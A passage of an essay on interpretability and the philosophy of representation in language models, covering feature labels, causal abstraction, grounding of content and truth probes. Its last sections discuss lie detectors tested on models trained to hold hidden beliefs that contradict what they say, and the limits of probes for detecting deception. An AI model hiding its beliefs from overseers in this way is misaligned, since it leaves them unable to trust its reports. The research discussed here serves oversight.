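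Ronge and colleagues found errors in individual labels. A latent in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B had the automatic label "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when they strongly suppressed the latent. Another latent, labelled as referring to drinks such as wine and coffee, was active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A third, labelled as referring to climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

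The activations and the intervention both favour the label "the token 'coff'" over "coffee", although one prompt is limited evidence. Suppressing the latent stopped the model from writing "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral, which suppressing a representation of coffee should not do. This counts against the defence that the latent represents coffee and misrepresents coffins as coffee. Anyone could have found the error in the coffee label by trying a few other words containing "coff".

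The last failure is an illusion that interventions themselves can create. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how it can arise when researchers patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for prompts about Rome and −1 for prompts about Paris, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every real prompt, but changing it would affect later layers. Patching along the diagonal between the two axes, from a Rome prompt into a Paris prompt, moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). If the change in the second coordinate makes the model write about Rome, the diagonal will look like the direction that represents the city.

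The diagonal carries information about the city and also affects the output, but that information doesn't produce the effect. Patching each coordinate separately would show this, because neither patch changes the output. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the paper's definition of an illusion was too broad, since some good explanations also meet it. Both sides disagree about how to interpret interventions, and they can pursue the question with further experiments. The dispute does show that the use condition must require the system to use the same information that the vehicle carries.

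### Can any network run any algorithm?

Real networks rarely have a neat set of neurons for each variable in an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained to compare two pairs, no groups of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but directions found by rotating the activation space did. Causal abstraction therefore has to allow some redescription of the network, and the difficulty is deciding how much.

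Their example shows how strange a redescription can be. A circuit works out the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and separately records whether the first two match but never uses the record. No single part registers whether the last two match. But we can define a new variable, "the record equals the final answer", which is true exactly when the last two match. With that variable and suitably complicated interventions, the circuit counts as carrying out the original algorithm.

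In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that solves it if we allow any invertible redescription of each layer. The conditions are that the set of possible inputs is countable, every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, every layer has, for each output, some activation that produces it, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. Philosophers have raised similar worries about brains and computers since at least the 1980s, when Hilary Putnam argued that simple definitions of computation let almost any physical system count as running almost any program.

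The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They trained flexible non-linear maps to align Pythia models with an algorithm that tracks the order in which the names appear. The interventions matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A flexible enough map can perform the computation itself, as a powerful enough probe can. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

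Geiger and colleagues reply that these mappings are hard to find. They also say that even multi-layer reversible networks failed to learn them, but that claim is too broad. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on comparing two pairs, such networks learned near-perfect mappings for two of the three algorithms. Only the third, which requires the network to store a copy of the first input, stayed at about 50%.

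Their better reply is that a good explanation should predict new behaviour. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some redescription makes the interventions match, but deny that every such match is a good explanation. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on new inputs or after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the general algorithm, and can tell up from down, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A mapping that fits only the original examples gives no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed a similar test. The model and the algorithm matched poorly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

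Whether this reply brings in a theory of content depends on what counts as a new instance of the same task. The hand-built network follows the algorithm exactly on zeros and ones. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so the relations agree, but |a − b| − 0.99(a + b) is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network outputs that the relations differ. That output is a mistake if the task covers numbers of any size, but irrelevant if it covers only zeros and ones. A researcher can specify the task, as Harding does, and then test whether a proposed algorithm predicts the network's behaviour across it. This requires a standard of correctness, but not a theory of where that standard comes from.

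Geiger and colleagues go a little further. They think explaining behaviour nobody has yet observed will take more than causal role, and will require mappings suited to how a system works and learns. Following Shea, they also find it sensible to attribute representations only where these help explain how the system generalises. This moves towards a theory of content, because facts about the system, and not just the researcher's choice of task, help determine what it represents. But a practitioner can test a mapping on new inputs, or after more training, without accepting that theory.

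## Whether features are about the world, and whether any are beliefs

Causal tests don't settle what a network's inputs and outputs are about, and a text-only language model reads and writes only text. Suppose an SAE latent is active on mentions of Paris in several languages, and amplifying it makes the model write about Paris. The latent might represent the city, or it might represent a pattern in how people use the word "Paris" and its translations. The activations and steering results fit both readings, and theories of content disagree about which is right.

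### The city or the word

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the sceptical case in 2020 with a story about an octopus. The octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistics of the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. However well it does this, it has never encountered a coconut, and nothing seems to connect its signal for "coconut" to coconuts.

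Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how vectors computed from text could be about anything except text, independently of the meaning human readers give the output. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Four of these link one representation to another: a word to sensory images, to other words, to what two speakers both understand, or to entries in a database. The fifth, referential grounding, links a representation to a thing in the world, so it is the kind that would make the latent about Paris.

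Training on images does not guarantee referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. That model would still have only recordings to work with, much as a language model has only text. If they are right, the Golden Gate Bridge latent's response to photographs doesn't show that the latent is about the bridge.

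Coelho Mollo and Millière's own answer is teleosemantic. On this view, a state must carry information about what it represents, and selection must have preserved the state because it carries that information. The information can pass through a long causal chain. People who know Paris write about it, so text carries information about the city, and most of us know about quarks and ancient cities just as indirectly. In a 2026 summary of the paper, they argue that fine-tuning can provide the selection when it rewards factual accuracy, since whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games. They also warn that a model's contents may not match human concepts, in which case "Paris" might be only a rough translation of what a state represents.

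On this account, a researcher would need the model's training history to find out what the Paris latent represents. They would have to check whether fine-tuning kept or strengthened the latent's direction because it made answers about Paris more accurate. A direction that formed during pretraining and played no part in the rewarded answers would not obviously count as representing the city.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts the teleosemantic framework but disputes the result. It argues that features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the wrong answer, so training selects for what raters believe. The objection is strong where raters rely on memory, but weaker where the reward comes from checking an answer against a map or running a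 program.

### Geography against word statistics

On a structural theory, vectors represent cities partly because relations among the vectors mirror relations among the cities. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies both informational and structural theories to language models and finds strong evidence that their activations represent the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is more cautious, because structural matches are easy to find. For example, distances among activations in a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids in another galaxy by chance. A match matters only if the system exploits it. Later processing must respond to the relations among the vectors, and the system's success must depend on how good the match is.

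Some evidence suggests that later processing does respond to such relations. Merullo and colleagues found that language models answer "What is the capital of Poland?" partly by adding a particular vector, which changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector changed "China" to "Beijing", although adding it had no effect in 37% of cases.

It is harder to establish whether success depends on the match, because researchers must first decide what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to state the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams determines the task from how the model was trained. Pretraining rewards probable text, while human feedback can reward true answers. But even a model trained only to predict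 text might represent real geography as an intermediate step. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start with the correct capital and then change the answer.

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would adjust the relations among a model's activations to fit either real geography or word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. The experiment needs cases where the two differ, such as Australia, which text may associate more strongly with Sydney than with the capital, Canberra. Paris is a poor test case because it is both the capital of France and the French city that people write about most.

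An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 came close to this. They pushed the activations for a city away from the values that matched its true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. But they did not test the rival match between the activations and word statistics. They also scored purely pretrained models on whether their answers were true, whereas Williams thinks such models should be scored on whether their answers were probable. The full experiment's result would matter even to someone who rejects structural theories, because a model that relies on word statistics is likely to make mistakes wherever people write more about the wrong city.

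### Meaning from other concepts, or from outside

On conceptual-role, or inferentialist, theories, a state's content depends on its relations to other states, such as the inference from "she is in Paris" to "she is in France". A Paris latent could then have its content without any direct link to the city. The evidence would be circuits showing which other latents it activates and which conclusions it supports. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that text-only models suit this approach, which treats truth and reference as part of linguistic practice rather than as relations to things outside language.

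Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something else must pick out the one that fits our world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that this fit comes from traces left in language by people's use of words to refer to things, which training can turn into stable numerical relations. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes the theory depend on the world again, because the traces come from people's dealings with things.

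Externalists hold that facts outside a system help to fix its content. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend this view for AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). The classic argument is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which a different liquid plays the role of water and the inhabitants' word "water" refers to that liquid. Suppose that two models have identical weights, but one was trained on our text and the other on text from a duplicate planet. On an externalist theory, their Paris latents would be about different cities. A researcher could not discover this with any probe or intervention, and would have to find out where the training text came from.

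Chalmers suggests that interpretability can often avoid the problem by using narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. A description such as "the clear liquid around here" can replace "water" and explain nearly as much. For someone monitoring a model, "the city that people call the capital of France" would usually be as good a label as "Paris".

### Do latents break meanings into parts?

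Conceptual-role theories are often combined with holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other words. SAEs seem to threaten holism. If an SAE rebuilds the activation for "king" from latents for "royal", "masculine" and "leader", perhaps the meaning of "king" is just a combination of simpler meanings.

Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that this doesn't follow. If someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips, many of the strips will be interchangeable and can be recombined to make the words, but they aren't parts of the words' meanings.

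Real latents also make poor building blocks. Grindrod looks at how a small one-layer model processes the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Only four latents contribute noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", another to first-person contexts, and another to verbs involving the body. Most of the contribution comes from the "grow" latent, so the analysis hardly breaks the meaning down. Training an SAE for sparsity can make this worse by favoring one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square".

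Grindrod concludes that latents belong beside words in a single network of similarities, which is compatible with holism as long as the features can be counted. That condition is not trivial, because a third direction lies between any two. He relies on the intuition that nothing meaningful lies halfway between a latent for salt and one for air conditioning. The weekday experiment by Gupta and colleagues gives firmer support in one case, since the model treated the ring as seven separate days. On a holist view, a researcher would check the label "Paris" by testing whether the latent has similar neighbours in other SAEs and models.

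### From concepts to beliefs

Even if a latent represents Paris, it is only a concept. Chalmers argues that safety researchers also need to know a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might have one as its goal.

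A system need not have a mind to have these attitudes. Chalmers allows for a broader kind, under which a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

The most studied candidate for a belief is a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) review the early attempts to find one in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that identified true statements with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would give about 50%). It fell even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. A probe that had learned which words usually go together would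 fail in a similar way.

Another early method, by Burns and colleagues, used no labels and looked for a direction that gave consistent answers to a statement and its negation. It also proved fragile. Many properties besides truth are consistent in this way, such as being believed by most Westerners.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a direction can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

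- Accuracy requires the direction to be right about most things that the model should know.
- Coherence requires it to treat a statement and its negation as opposites, to survive rephrasing, and to work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- Uniformity requires the same way of reading the direction to work across subjects, from cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use requires the model to rely on the direction in a way that suits a belief. If researchers push the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, a model asked which of two record players is cheaper should start recommending the $75 one over the $50 one.

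Use is the hardest condition to test because honest and deceptive models both benefit from true beliefs but say different things based on them. A researcher therefore needs some idea of a model's goals to find out what it believes.

The conditions come from decision theory, the philosophy of belief and machine-learning practice. Herrmann and Levinstein set aside the question of how words refer, so researchers can apply the conditions without a settled theory of content. But a question like the one about the city and the word also arises for whole sentences, because a direction might represent what is true or only what people commonly assert. Testing the direction on common misconceptions, which are false but often asserted, would help to distinguish the two.

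Marks and Tegmark responded to the negation failures in 2023 with datasets that included negated and compound statements. They took the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Moving activations along this direction could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. This was evidence of use, although the model's only task was to judge whether statements were true. The direction also seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

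### Lie detectors in 2026

Recent studies have mostly tested such probes as lie detectors. This use is demanding because lying means saying something one believes to be false.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney 2026) compared two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that reads a model's written reasoning. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when prompts induced the models to lie. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The probes and the probability classifier became much less accurate. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had used written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

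When a model plays a character, a truth probe may detect what is true or what the character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight probes, and many failed to identify the falsehoods. If a direction represents "true according to the speaker", it is working correctly when it marks a conspiracy theorist's claims as true. But the probes did especially badly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt, which suggests that some had learned cues that accompany falsehood, such as the prompt itself. Von Klinski and colleagues recommend training data that separates truth from such cues.

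Models clearly have directions that correlate with truth, and some of these affect the models' outputs. "Truth direction" is a reasonable label for a probe's result on a particular dataset, but "belief" is premature because the results so far don't identify a direction that does well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief.

### Logging thoughts and translating activations

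Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal for interpretability, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take in a system's computations, along with relevant facts about its environment, and list its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a particular queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Existing methods provide parts of this. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match names with countries, then combined them to read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for kinds of proposition that researchers choose in advance. SAEs are more open-ended, and a researcher could log every active latent at every token. But the log would include latents that may not mark concepts, such as the sycophancy latent.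 Chalmers also thinks there can't be a separate latent for every proposition, and he sees no clear evidence that SAEs capture goals or probabilities.

Editing a fact is also not the same as editing a belief. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given "Rome has a tower called", it did not complete it with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed how the model used the information, but the result lacked the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

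A complete theory of content, combined with full knowledge of a system's computations and environment, would in principle make thought logging possible. No such theory is available yet, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

Tools that translate activations into text can express whole propositions, which may make them look like a shortcut. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey described such translation as tractable but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

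A translation is a feature label in the form of a sentence, so researchers can test it by prediction and intervention like any other label. They can also try the translator on models with hidden beliefs, like Cooney's, as long as they have established those beliefs independently. If the translator is a language model, it might generate a plausible sentence from the topic alone. Scoring translations by topic would not catch this, because a translator that turned "don't kill humans" into "kill humans" would still get the topic right, as would one that reported a goal as a belief.
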